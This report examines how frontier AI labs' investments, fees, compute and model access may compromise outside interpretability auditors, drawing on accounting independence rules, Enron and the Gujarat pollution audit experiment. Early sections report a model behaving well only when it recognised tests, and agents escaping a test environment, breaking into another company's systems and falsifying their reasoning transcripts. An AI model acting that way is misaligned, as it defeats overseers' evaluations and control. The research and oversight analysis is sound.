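# Frontier AI labs' investment in interpretability startups and the independence of outside auditors

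## How AI companies can be tied to the outside groups that study their models

Interpretability research explains an AI model's behaviour by studying its internal computations. Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable models, have their own interpretability teams. The best-known labs are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A handful of startups and non-profits outside the labs do similar work. Several of these depend on the labs for something they cannot easily get elsewhere: investment, fees, computing power, permission to look inside a model, or donations from lab employees.

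Some of the same groups also audit the labs. An audit here means an outside examination that lets the public or a regulator rely on a company's claims. If a lab announces that its new model does not deceive users, hardly anyone outside the company can check the claim except an auditor to whom the lab gives access. But the auditor may need the lab's money or goodwill to stay in business, and readers then have to decide how much to trust its report.

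### Looking inside a model

A large language model is a neural network, in practice a very long list of numbers, called weights, that training has gradually adjusted. The network turns a user's question into numbers and passes them through a stack of layers. Researchers call the intermediate values at each layer activations. *The Story So Far*, a lay account of the field, points out that whoever runs the network can see the simulated neurons, the connections between them, and which neurons respond to a given question. Knowing what any of this means is much harder. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that developers do not understand how their own creations work, and that people who find this alarming are right to be concerned.

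One common method is to train a small classifier, called a probe, to recognise something from the activations, such as whether a reply is false. Another is steering, in which researchers find a pattern of activations that goes with some concept, add or subtract it while the model runs, and observe what changes. Google DeepMind's interpretability team describes an example from Anthropic, a rival lab, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests, and it behaved well in them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted the pattern that went with being tested, the rate rose to roughly 8%. An outsider who could only chat with the model would have measured 0%, though 8% may not be the true rate either, because the correction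 was only partial.

Only the developer can grant outsiders access to the weights of a closed model such as Claude, because they are stored on the developer's servers. Anyone can get full access to an open-weight model by downloading it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access into three levels. With black-box access, an evaluator can send queries and read the outputs, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as some activations or the probabilities the model gives to each possible next word. White-box access provides all the activations and gradients (measures of how small changes inside the network would alter the result) and lets the evaluator retrain the model. Most interpretability work needs at least grey-box access.

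Labs have legitimate reasons to limit evaluators' access. Charnock and colleagues explain that an evaluator who sees word probabilities may be able to work out a model's size and architecture, and one with deeper access may recover parts of the model itself. They think labs could manage most of this risk by keeping the weights and letting evaluators run their tools through an interface. The lab would still decide what evaluators could access through the interface and for how long. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives 20 business days as the appropriate minimum for most evaluations.

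Researchers disagree about how much auditors lose without internal access. Casper and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argued that internal access lets auditors attack a model more strongly and interpret it more thoroughly. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the necessary minimum because tests of outputs reflect how a system behaves in practice. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, ran experiments relevant to both positions. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors on three tasks, and varied how many layers each auditor could see, how many queries it could make and how large it was.

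How much an auditor gained from seeing inside a model depended on the task. The auditor gained very little when estimating whether a classifier gives two groups of people different average scores, because that difference depends only on the outputs. In another task, the auditor had to catch a developer who passed off a model's response to one input as its response to another. An auditor who saw only the final yes-or-no prediction did no better than chance, however many queries it made, but did better as it saw more of the internals.

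Goyal and colleagues tested lie detection on four open-weight language models. They scored each auditor by the chance that it would rank a random lie above a random honest reply, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The average score was 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no access to the hidden layers, 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and that same layer. Deeper layers added almost nothing. The result is limited because the lies in training were ones that the researchers had instructed the models to tell. On kinds of lie that the auditors had not met before, the average fell from 0.99 to 0.67, even with access to every layer. Internal access clearly helps auditors detect deception, but it does not give them a working lie detector. An outside team would also have to ask the developer for access to repeat the experiment on a closed model.

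The alternative to reading activations is to read what the model writes, and that may be getting less reliable. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Agents can also falsify their written reasoning, as a breach in July 2026 showed. AI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI trying to reconstruct events. According to *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), they worked mostly from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' written reasoning, and METR found that the agents had falsified passages in roughly 7% of those it evaluated. The investigators could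 not query the main model involved. Henry concedes that better access might not have solved the problem, because the tools for interpreting such a long and complex episode are still at an early stage.

### Research partner, toolmaker, auditor

Outside groups do three different jobs for labs. A research partner works on an open scientific problem with a lab's staff and publishes the result, which other scientists can try to reproduce. A toolmaker sells the lab software or services, and the lab soon learns whether they work. An auditor assesses the lab for people who cannot check the findings themselves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) defines such an audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep access to non-public information. Because the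 evidence stays confidential, the public must rely largely on the auditor's judgement, so the demand for independence applies to auditing rather than to the other two jobs. A lab that buys shares in a toolmaker is doing ordinary business, and the purchase becomes a public concern only when the toolmaker issues a finding about the lab's safety.

One organisation can do all three jobs. Transluce, a non-profit, conducts research, and *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) sets out its plan to train an AI system that answers questions about other models, such as whether a model has an objective it would deny if asked. Transluce also offers a product, Docent, for analysing the behaviour of AI agents. In November 2026, it said in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its staff would spend six weeks inside OpenAI reviewing the company's internal alignment evaluations.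 Combining these jobs is legitimate, and skill at one is a good qualification for the others. But a group that sold a lab its monitoring software and later audited the lab's monitoring would be assessing its own product.

### How a tie could bend a finding

An auditor can favor a lab without publishing anything false. It can choose a question whose answer is likely to suit the lab, soften the wording, delay publication until the model is on sale, or publish nothing. Each kind of tie to the lab makes some of these easier than others.

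Equity can create ties in either direction. A lab may own part of the outside group, as Anthropic does with the interpretability startup Goodfire. Founders who expect to need the lab's money again in the next funding round have a reason to choose research questions it will like. The auditor's staff may also own shares in the lab, often because they used to work there, which gives them a financial reason to soften or delay a damning report. Brundage and colleagues want lead auditors to hold no direct stake in the company they audit. They would let other team members keep their stakes if they disclose them, because so many of the field's experts hold shares in frontier labs that a complete ban could leave too few people to do the work.

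Fees are the most familiar tie. A contract can rule out payment that depends on the result, which is an obvious bribe, but as Brundage and colleagues point out, it cannot easily remove the auditor's suspicion that the next job depends on favourable findings. This pressure starts before any testing, when the two sides agree the scope and the auditor can leave out an awkward question without writing anything false. The auditor faces it again when the client comments on the draft. The pressure grows with fee dependence, the share of the auditor's income that comes from one client, and auditors have only a few frontier labs to choose from.

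Compute credits, meaning free or discounted use of a company's models or hardware, mostly affect what a group studies. Testing AI agents at scale is expensive, so a group with credits for one lab's models will tend to study those models in ways the lab is happy to keep supporting, and it may never propose a project that would put the credits at risk. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* allows the organisation to accept credits but requires it to disclose them.

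Model access can tie an outside group to a lab, and a financial disclosure can miss this tie because no money changes hands. For interpretability, access may matter more than fees, because a group can look for another client but cannot get a closed model's activations elsewhere. Developers take part in evaluations voluntarily, and access to the next model depends on staying on good terms with them. Brundage and colleagues warn that assessors may feel implicit pressure to avoid findings or disclosures that would endanger their access, and that fear of bad publicity could lead them to soften critical conclusions. The warning deserves some weight because Brundage's co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, who work under these conditions. They describe a risk in the arrangements and do not accuse anyone of having given in to this pressure. Access can also delay publication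 if the lab grants it on condition that it may review the report first.

Donations from a lab's employees or shareholders can tie a non-profit to the lab indirectly. Even if the donor never mentions the lab, much of their wealth may be in its shares, and the people running the non-profit know that a finding that hurts the lab could shrink next year's donations. That gives them a reason to delay a damaging report or to choose subjects that embarrass no one in particular. The same concern applies to larger funders. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Redwood Research runs on a $36 million grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, whose next wave of money depends on the stock-market listings of two companies. However, donors may give because they worry about the labs, and some would welcome a harsh report.

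The prospect of a job at a lab can influence individual evaluators, even if their organisation takes nothing from any lab. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on dedicated safety evaluation of frontier AI, so an evaluator who hopes to join a lab may well be assessing future colleagues. A public quarrel might lose them a job, which gives them a reason to phrase criticism carefully. People also move from labs to evaluation organisations. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026), a critic of the evaluation field, gives the example of Guidelight, whose chief executive was once OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser. Someone with that history knows where to look for problems, but may also share the company's assumptions about what needs checking.

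An auditor's need to protect its reputation counteracts all of these ties. An auditor nobody believes can't sell its audits, and one that missed a serious fault would find it hard to recover. How far this concern outweighs the influence of the ties is an empirical question.

### Independence in fact and in appearance

Accountants distinguish independence in fact from independence in appearance. An auditor is independent in fact if ties to the company do not influence its judgement, and independent in appearance if a reasonable and informed third party would see no reason to doubt that judgement. *Exploring The IESBA Code*, a guide from the accountants' federation IFAC, treats both as necessary.

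Suppose a small firm gets half its income from a contract with an AI lab, and the lab will decide in June whether to renew it. In May, the firm reports that it tested the lab's new model for deception and found nothing wrong. The tests were sound, and nobody on the team thought about the renewal. The firm was independent in fact but not in appearance, because an outsider who knows about the June decision cannot tell its report from one by a firm that quietly dropped an awkward test. An auditor can also appear independent without being so in fact. It might have no visible ties to the lab but soften a report because its lead tester privately hopes for a job there.

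Outsiders can use contracts, share registers and donor lists, if someone publishes them, to judge whether auditors appear independent. Actual independence is much harder to observe. The best available method is to test it indirectly, by changing who pays the auditors and seeing whether their findings change.

### The organisations

Six organisations have ties of these kinds, in different mixtures:

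- Goodfire is an interpretability startup; besides Anthropic's shareholding, it has held talks with OpenAI about an acquisition or partnership, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*.
- Transluce specialises in evaluations that use a model's internals, and takes donations from employees of OpenAI and Anthropic.
- METR evaluates what AI agents can do and how well labs keep them under control.
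- Apollo Research tests models mainly for deception.
- FAR.AI tests safeguards, including how well they resist jailbreaks, the prompts people use to get round a model's restrictions.
- Epoch AI collects data on AI progress and measures models against benchmarks.

METR, FAR.AI and Epoch AI do little or no interpretability, but their funding arrangements offer the clearest comparison for the groups that do.

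## Independence rules for financial auditors

An outside auditor checks a company's accounts for shareholders and lenders, who cannot inspect the books themselves. Accountants have argued for decades about which ties to a client should disqualify an auditor. The collapse of Enron, an energy company that had become a trader of energy contracts, did the most to shape the present American rules. Enron was the seventh largest listed company in the United States when it declared bankruptcy on 2 December 2001. Its outside auditor was Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms in the world.

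### What went wrong at Enron

Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, about $25 million for the audit and about $27 million for consulting, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002). Andersen also did internal auditing for Enron, the checks a company runs on itself for its own managers. Enron's directors liked the combination. Robert Jaedicke, who chaired the board's audit committee for more than ten years, maintained that Enron benefited from having Andersen on hand every day and designing complex transactions from the start.

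At Enron, Andersen's auditors had to check structures that Andersen's consultants had helped to build. Enron's chief financial officer ran a set of private funds, called LJM, that did business with Enron and profited at its expense. Andersen charged $5.7 million for advice on LJM and one other partnership, on top of its regular audit fees. It also advised on the Raptors, four entities that Enron used to hedge its investments, although the hedges were backed mostly by Enron's own stock. In 2001 Andersen concluded that the accounting method it had recommended for the Raptors broke accounting rules. The correction cut Enron's shareholder equity by $1.2 billion, and several directors said this first made them realise the company was in trouble.

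People at Andersen had worried much earlier, and in February 2001 they met to discuss the finance chief's conflicts of interest and whether to keep Enron as a client. They kept it. According to Fox News (2015), they estimated that Enron's fees could reach $100 million a year and judged that they could manage the risks. The next month, at Enron's request, Andersen removed Carl Bass, a senior partner, from overseeing the Enron work. Enron's directors told Senate investigators that they had known nothing of these tensions. Their audit committee had formally reviewed Andersen's independence every year, but its members hardly spoke to Andersen outside board meetings. When a senator asked, Jaedicke said he had never known auditors to admit that they were too close to management, and that they "would not last very long if they did that."

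It is harder to say how much of this the consulting caused. In July 2002 the Congressional Research Service (2002) still treated it as an open question whether the consulting had compromised Andersen's independence. The overlap of roles clearly mattered for the Raptors, since an auditor who rejected them would have been rejecting a colleague's work. But even if Andersen had sold Enron only the audit, it would still have had $25 million a year to lose. Andersen also had one of the best reputations in the business to protect, but this did not keep it out of the scandal, which it did not survive.

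### What Congress changed

The Senate subcommittee recommended barring a company's outside auditor from also selling it internal auditing or consulting. Later that month the U.S. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which adopted most of this recommendation. The act bars auditors from selling certain services to publicly traded clients, including bookkeeping, internal auditing, legal advice and the design of financial computer systems. Other services, such as tax advice, need advance approval from the client's audit committee.

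The Act also requires the partner who leads an audit to hand over after five years. It bars an accounting firm from auditing a company whose chief executive or chief financial officer worked on that company's audit for the firm during the previous year, a rule known as the cooling-off period. It gives the power to hire the auditor, set its pay and oversee its work to an audit committee of directors who hold no other paid role at the company. Congress did not require companies to change audit firms at fixed intervals, but it ordered a study of the idea.

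The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies in the United States, had anticipated part of the problem when it updated its independence rules in 2000. Its *Revision of the Commission's Auditor Independence Requirements* tightened the limits on consulting and other non-audit work, but relaxed those on investments and jobs so that they applied to fewer of an audit firm's staff and their relatives. Andersen earned its $27 million from consulting for Enron that same year.

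### The SEC's Rule 2-01

Most of the American bans are now in Rule 2-01, the first rule in the SEC's *Qualifications and Reports of Accountants*. The rule begins with a general test, under which accountants are not independent if they cannot judge the client objectively and impartially, or if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would conclude that they cannot. In applying the test, the SEC first considers whether a relationship gives the accountant and client a shared or conflicting interest, has the accountant audit their own work, or makes the accountant in effect the client's manager or employee, or its advocate.

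Specific bans follow. Several have no minimum size, so that a single share or a token commission is enough to disqualify the firm.

| Tie | Banned at any size | Banned only above a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor invests in client | Direct investments by the firm, the audit team, its superiors, other partners in the lead partner's office, or their spouses and dependants | Holdings above 5% by the firm's other partners and professional staff; indirect investments that are material |
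| Client invests in auditor | Direct investments by the client itself | Holdings above 5% by the client's officers and directors |
| Joint business | Direct business relationships | Indirect business relationships that are material |
| Contingent fees | Any fee or commission that depends on a finding or result | (no threshold) |

The ban on owning shares in a client covers the people doing the audit, everyone who supervises them, up to the firm's chief executive, and anyone senior who has spent ten hours or more on other work for the client. Brundage and colleagues' proposal for AI is much looser and would ban direct stakes only for lead auditors. The SEC gives someone who inherits a client's shares 30 days to sell them, and a firm taking on a new client can comply by getting rid of its investment before it signs the engagement letter or starts work.

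The ban on a client owning part of its auditor is the closest match to a lab owning shares in an interpretability firm. Under Rule 2-01, an accountant is not independent when the client "has, or has agreed to acquire, any direct investment in the accounting firm". Stocks, bonds, notes and options all count, as would a purchase that has been signed but not completed. If Goodfire were an accounting firm and Anthropic its audit client, Anthropic's shareholding would disqualify Goodfire, regardless of the shareholding's size or how carefully Goodfire kept its auditors away from its investors. The allowance for new clients would not obviously help, because it applies to auditors' investments in clients, with no mention of the reverse. On a plain reading, a client that had held shares in the firm during the year under audit could not fix the problem by selling them just before the work began.

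The SEC also counts a client's affiliates as part of the client. These include its parent company, its subsidiaries and, if the stakes are large enough to be material, companies that have significant influence over it or that it significantly influences. A similar ban in AI could therefore apply to an auditor partly owned by one of a lab's major backers, even if the lab itself held no shares in the auditor.

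These rules do not currently apply to Goodfire, because Rule 2-01 covers only accountants who report on companies under the securities laws. The rule allows a company to invest in an accounting firm and still hire it for other work, but the firm may not certify that company's accounts. The same distinction would suit interpretability firms, which could work for a company that invests in them but not certify it.

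Accountants now face a similar problem because private equity and venture capital funds have been buying into audit firms, and a fund that owns part of an auditor may also have stakes in companies the auditor examines. In a December 2025 speech, the SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, acknowledged that these investments give firms capital but warned that they bring risks to audit quality and independence (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *SEC's Chief Accountant Speaks on SEC and PCAOB Developments*, 2025). His office is reviewing the rules, but he has denied that the aim is to loosen them (Ho, *SEC Chief Accountant Hohl Dispels Rumors of Weakening Auditor Independence Rules*, 2026). Any proposal to change the SEC's own rules will come in 2027 at the earliest, according to the Center for Audit Quality's *Conversation with SEC Leaders* (2026), so Rule 2-01 stands for now.

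#### Business, jobs and services

An auditor may not go into business with its client, but it may buy the client's products as an ordinary customer. For example, the firm that audits a telephone company can have a telephone contract with it. By the same logic, an AI auditor could pay the normal price to query a lab's models, but developing and selling a product with the lab would disqualify it. The rule also bans nearly all loans between auditor and client, except ordinary consumer borrowing such as a home mortgage from a client bank.

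Employment rules cover moves between the audit firm and the client in both directions. No current partner or professional employee of the audit firm may work for the client or sit on its board. Someone who leaves the audit team for a senior financial post at the client triggers the cooling-off period. Under the SEC's rule, the year must have passed before audit work begins for the financial year in which the client hires the person, so the wait can be longer than twelve months. Team members who worked ten hours or fewer on the audit are exempt, unless they led it or reviewed its quality. People who move from the client to the auditor have no fixed waiting period, but they must stay out of any audit that covers a period when they worked for the client. Under an equivalent rule, a former OpenAI employee who joined an evaluation firm could work on its assessments of Google DeepMind immediately,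 but on its assessments of OpenAI only for models and systems from after their departure.

An auditor may provide the first five services on the forbidden list, including bookkeeping, valuations and financial computer systems, if it is reasonable to conclude that the results will not come up in the audit. The exception exists because the ban on these services is meant to stop auditors from reviewing their own work. Under an equivalent rule, a group that sold a lab its monitoring software might still be allowed to audit something the software does not touch. The exception does not cover managing the client, recruiting its executives or arguing its case in court as a paid expert, since each of these puts the auditor on the client's side whatever the subject.

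An auditor may not take a contingent fee, meaning one that depends on what it finds, for the audit or for any other service or product it sells the client. A related provision bars audit partners from earning bonuses for selling the client anything besides audits. Otherwise, a partner could benefit personally from keeping the client happy, even if the firm got no reward for a clean opinion.

The SEC relaxes some of the bans for small firms. The five-year limit on lead partners does not apply to a firm with fewer than five listed clients and fewer than ten partners if the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the inspectorate created by Sarbanes-Oxley, reviews each affected audit at least once every three years. A very small firm has no other partner who can take over, so the SEC accepts an outside inspection instead. Many AI evaluation groups would have the same difficulty, but they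 have no inspectorate whose reviews could replace rotation.

### Limits on fees from one client

Rule 2-01 sets no numerical limit on the share of an audit firm's income that may come from one client, so the general test applies. Other regimes do set limits, and the most widely used are those of the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA), whose code many countries adopt or copy. The code sets different limits for public interest entities (mainly listed companies, banks and insurers) than for other clients.

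IESBA's *Revisions to the Fee-related Provisions of the Code* (2021) limits the share of an audit firm's total fees that comes from one audit client. For a public interest entity, the limit is 15%. If the client's share exceeds that for two consecutive years, the firm must consider having an outside accountant review the second year's work before it signs the opinion, and must get the review if it would reduce the risk to an acceptable level. After five years above 15%, the firm must resign. For other clients, the limit is 30%, the outside review comes in the fifth year, and the firm never has to resign.

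Suppose an AI evaluation firm takes in $10 million a year. One large lab pays it $4 million, or 40% of its income, three smaller clients pay $1 million each, and the remaining $3 million comes from unrelated customers, none of them large. If the accountants' code applied and the lab counted as a public interest entity, the firm would have to consider whether it needed an outside review in the second year and drop the lab as a client after the fifth. To get down to 15% while keeping the full contract, it would need a total income of $4 million ÷ 0.15, or about $26.7 million, so other clients would have to bring in another $16.7 million. Alternatively, if income from other clients stayed at $6 million, the firm could cut the lab's contract to about $1.06 million.

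A firm that earned all its income from audit fees would need at least seven clients of equal size to stay within the 15% limit, because each of six clients would provide 16.7% of its income and each of seven would provide 14.3%. There may not be seven frontier labs in the market for an outside audit. A firm with three lab clients, each at the limit, would have to get the other 55% of its income elsewhere.

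IESBA allows an exception after the fifth year if there is a compelling public-interest reason to continue, such as a lack of other firms able to do the work. The accountants' regulator or professional body has to agree, and the outside reviews continue. AI evaluators could easily claim a lack of alternatives because their field is so small, but no comparable body exists to judge that claim.

The European Union has its own 15% rule in *Regulation (EU) No 537/2014* (2014). Jaceczko (2026) explains in *Limit on audit firm fees according to EU Regulation No. 537/2014* that an audit firm that exceeds the limit in each of three consecutive years must tell the client's audit committee and discuss how to protect its independence. If the fees stay above 15%, the committee can let the firm continue for at most two more years, and only on objective grounds. Jaceczko reads this as excluding reasons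 such as convenience or management's preference. Britain is stricter about listed companies. ICAEW, an institute of British accountants, says a firm can normally earn up to 5% of its income from a listed client without taking further steps.

The EU bans auditors from selling certain non-audit services to public interest entities and limits what they can earn from the services it permits. Once an auditor has sold permitted services to such an entity for three years in a row, its fees for them may not exceed 70% of its average audit fee over the last three years. Services that the law requires the auditor to provide do not count. If Andersen's audit fees from Enron had averaged $25 million, a similar cap would have limited its consulting fees to $17.5 million, compared with the $27 million it charged. Jaceczko points out that the Polish finance ministry's interpretation leaves a gap, because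 each audit firm calculates the cap for itself and sales by other firms in the same international network do not count.

A limit on fee dependence would have done much less about Enron. For Enron's $52 million in fees to exceed 15% of Andersen's income, the firm would have had to earn less than $347 million a year, and its revenue was in the billions. Enron was one of Andersen's largest clients but provided only a tiny share of its revenue, yet the account mattered a great deal to the partners who handled it. IESBA recognises that a client can matter enormously to one partner or office and suggests remedies, such as making sure the partner's pay does not depend much on that client, but it sets no numerical limit. An AI evaluator with several lab clients could pass a 15% test even if the team working for its biggest client depended heavily on that client.

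### The company pays, and the law makes it open its books

Under all of these rules, the company being audited still chooses the auditor and pays the bill. Sarbanes-Oxley moved the choice from managers to an audit committee, which is a real improvement if the committee does its job, though Enron also had an audit committee. The committee's members are still directors of the company, and the fee still comes from the company's money. IESBA acknowledges that fees negotiated and paid by the client create a self-interest threat to the auditor's independence and may also expose the auditor to intimidation. The board accepts the practice on the ground that people who use financial statements generally accept it too. Researchers have tested whether the practice changes what auditors report, most directly in an experiment with environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

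Strict bans also burden clients. In June 2026 Hohl said that representatives of a company had told him independence restrictions left them with no choice of auditor. According to Ho, Hohl accepted that large multinationals can turn only to the biggest firms. A company in that position might have to cancel a consulting contract with a firm, or wait for it to run out, before that firm could audit it. It will do so because federal securities law requires listed companies to publish audited accounts.

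According to ICAEW, British law also lets an auditor look at a company's books and accounts at any time and require its officers and employees to supply whatever information the auditor thinks necessary, except material covered by legal privilege. The auditor therefore does not depend on the client's goodwill to get answers to awkward questions. The client can look for a new auditor the next year, but the new one will have the same right. Small companies are mostly exempt from audit.

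Lawmakers can also narrow these duties. In May 2026 the SEC proposed exempting most listed companies from an Enron-era requirement to have an outside auditor test their internal safeguards against misreporting, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Proposes Scaling Back Auditor Testing of Fraud Safeguards* (2026). The companies would still have to maintain the safeguards, tell investors how well they work, and have their accounts audited.

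An evaluator that a frontier lab hires has no comparable right to the lab's weights, activations or training records. The lab has no general legal duty to hire an evaluator, and AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations that the AI Evaluator Forum published in December 2025, does not create such a duty. A strict independence rule would therefore work differently here than in financial auditing. When the SEC bars a client from owning part of its auditor, the client sells its shares or finds another firm, and the audit still takes place. If an interpretability firm turned down a lab's investment to stay independent, the lab might go without an audit.

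## The Gujarat audit experiment and other tests of whether the payer changes the findings

The independence rules for accountants assume that auditors go easier on clients who pay them. This is hard to check, because a lenient report on a bad company looks the same as an accurate report on a good one unless somebody measures the company again. Factory pollution is easier to check than most things, since a second team can sample the same chimney or drain. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, where four economists arranged such repeat sampling with the help of the state's pollution regulator. They also changed who hired and paid the auditors at about half of the factories.

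### How the experiment worked

Since 1996 Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to get an environmental audit every year. Each plant hires and pays an audit firm, which visits three times, samples the air and water, and sends its report to the plant and the regulator. The scheme has safeguards similar to those in financial auditing. An audit firm may serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, which is stricter than the American rule for accountants, and the regulator can disqualify auditors who file false reports.

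Before the study began, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but auditing a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, should have cost the auditor about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably skipping samples and making up the numbers.

The sample was 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers randomly chose about half of them, 233, for a reformed system that ran through 2009 and 2010. The other 240 went on hiring their own auditors. At the reformed plants, four things changed:

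- The researchers picked the auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges re-checked a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. They measured the same pollutants at the same spot. Auditors knew the odds of a re-check but not where it would come.
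- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked some of the ordinary plants, where auditors had no reason to expect it. The researchers could then compare reported and measured pollution under both systems.

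### What the auditors reported and what the re-checks measured

The clearest case is dust from boiler chimneys. At the ordinary plants, auditors reported that 7% of dust readings were above the legal limit, but 59% of the re-check readings were. Auditors also reported 73% of their readings as between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19% of the re-checks. A plant that passes narrowly is presumably less likely to attract attention than one that looks spotless. If the plants had been aiming just below the limit, the re-checks would have clustered there as well.

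Across all the pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings at ordinary plants were false passes, in which the auditor reported a legal level when the true level was illegal. The reforms cut false passes by about 80%, but auditors at the reformed plants still reported suspiciously many dust readings just under the limit (39%, against 14% in the re-checks).

Some firms worked under both systems at once, 15 of the 34 in the second year, so the researchers could test whether better auditors had signed up for the new one. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal when it worked at a plant under the new system. Its staff had the same training and equipment in both places, so the system must account for most of the difference.

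About six months after the last audits, a separate survey measured pollution at both groups of plants. Average levels were 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants, with nearly all of the reduction in water pollution. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, so the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Those plants had the most reason to cut pollution because an accurate audit put them at the greatest risk of punishment. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases where a plant was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where a plant was up to one and a half times over the limit.

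The size of the fall is less certain than the change in reporting. It depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. The fall shrank to 0.11 when the researchers capped the top 1% of readings. They argue that the extreme readings were real, because those plants had long records of violations.

### Why no single change gets the credit

The researchers introduced the reforms together, so comparing the two groups shows only their combined effect. They had too few plants to test each reform separately, and they doubted that some would work alone. If a central pool pays the auditor but the plant still chooses who does the audit, the auditor still has to please the plant. If the auditor gets a higher fee but faces no re-checks, they can keep the extra money without doing a better audit.

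The timing is some evidence that paying auditors for accuracy had an effect. That pay began only in the second year, and reported pollution at the reformed plants, which had fallen through the first year, jumped at that point by about 0.26 standard deviations. There was no such jump at the ordinary plants. But nobody randomised the timing, so anything else that changed for the reformed plants at the start of 2010 could also explain the jump. There is also tentative evidence that auditors working at ordinary plants became more accurate after a recent re-check, which suggests that the re-checks had some effect of their own.

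The Gujarat experiment showed that auditors misreported on a large scale when the client chose and paid them and hardly anyone checked their work, and that changing these conditions together mostly stopped the misreporting. It does not prove that taking payment out of the client's hands makes auditors truthful, because the re-checks may have caused most of the improvement.

### Credit ratings, drug trials and consulting fees

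In other fields, researchers have mostly had to compare auditors or scientists whose pay already came from different sources. That is weaker evidence, because payers choose whom to pay and what work to pay for.

A change in who paid credit rating agencies came close to an experiment. The agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay, and they used to charge investors for the grades. Moody's began charging the borrowers, known as issuers, in 1970, and Standard & Poor's followed in 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's while only Moody's charged issuers, but the gap disappeared once both did. Jiang and colleagues estimated that Standard & Poor's ratings rose by an average of a fifth of a rating category, enough to save an issuer about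 $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices.

The higher ratings could have been justified if issuers that paid an agency also told it more. However, ratings rose only for bonds that were likely to bring in larger fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a good grade, which fits the simpler explanation that paying gave issuers bargaining power.

Ratings can also be biased when investors pay for them. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) summarises research in which ratings tended to favour the paying investor's position, though less so when the rated company had sophisticated investors. An AI auditor that depends on donations from people who want the labs to slow down could likewise lean towards alarming findings.

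Medicine has the largest body of evidence. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* pooled 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the sponsor's product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. The reviewers rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low.

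The sponsored studies did as well as the others on the usual checks, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments, and they were better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment. Sloppier methods therefore can't explain their more favorable results. A company can test its drug against a weak competitor in an otherwise well-run trial, or it may sponsor products that it has good reason to think will work. The write-up may also contribute, because the conclusions of sponsored studies matched their own results less often than the conclusions of other studies did.

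Clinical trials with more company involvement also tend to report results more favourable to the company. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found favourable results in 92% of trials funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding.

The pattern does not hold everywhere. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* reports that 47% of industry-sponsored animal studies of statins, the cholesterol drugs, had favourable results, compared with 72% of the rest, although the difference could be due to chance. One plausible reason is that a company deciding whether to pay for human trials loses money if the animal results mislead it. An AI lab that hires an interpretability firm to debug a model similarly wants accurate findings, but it has less reason to want the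 complete findings in a public report.

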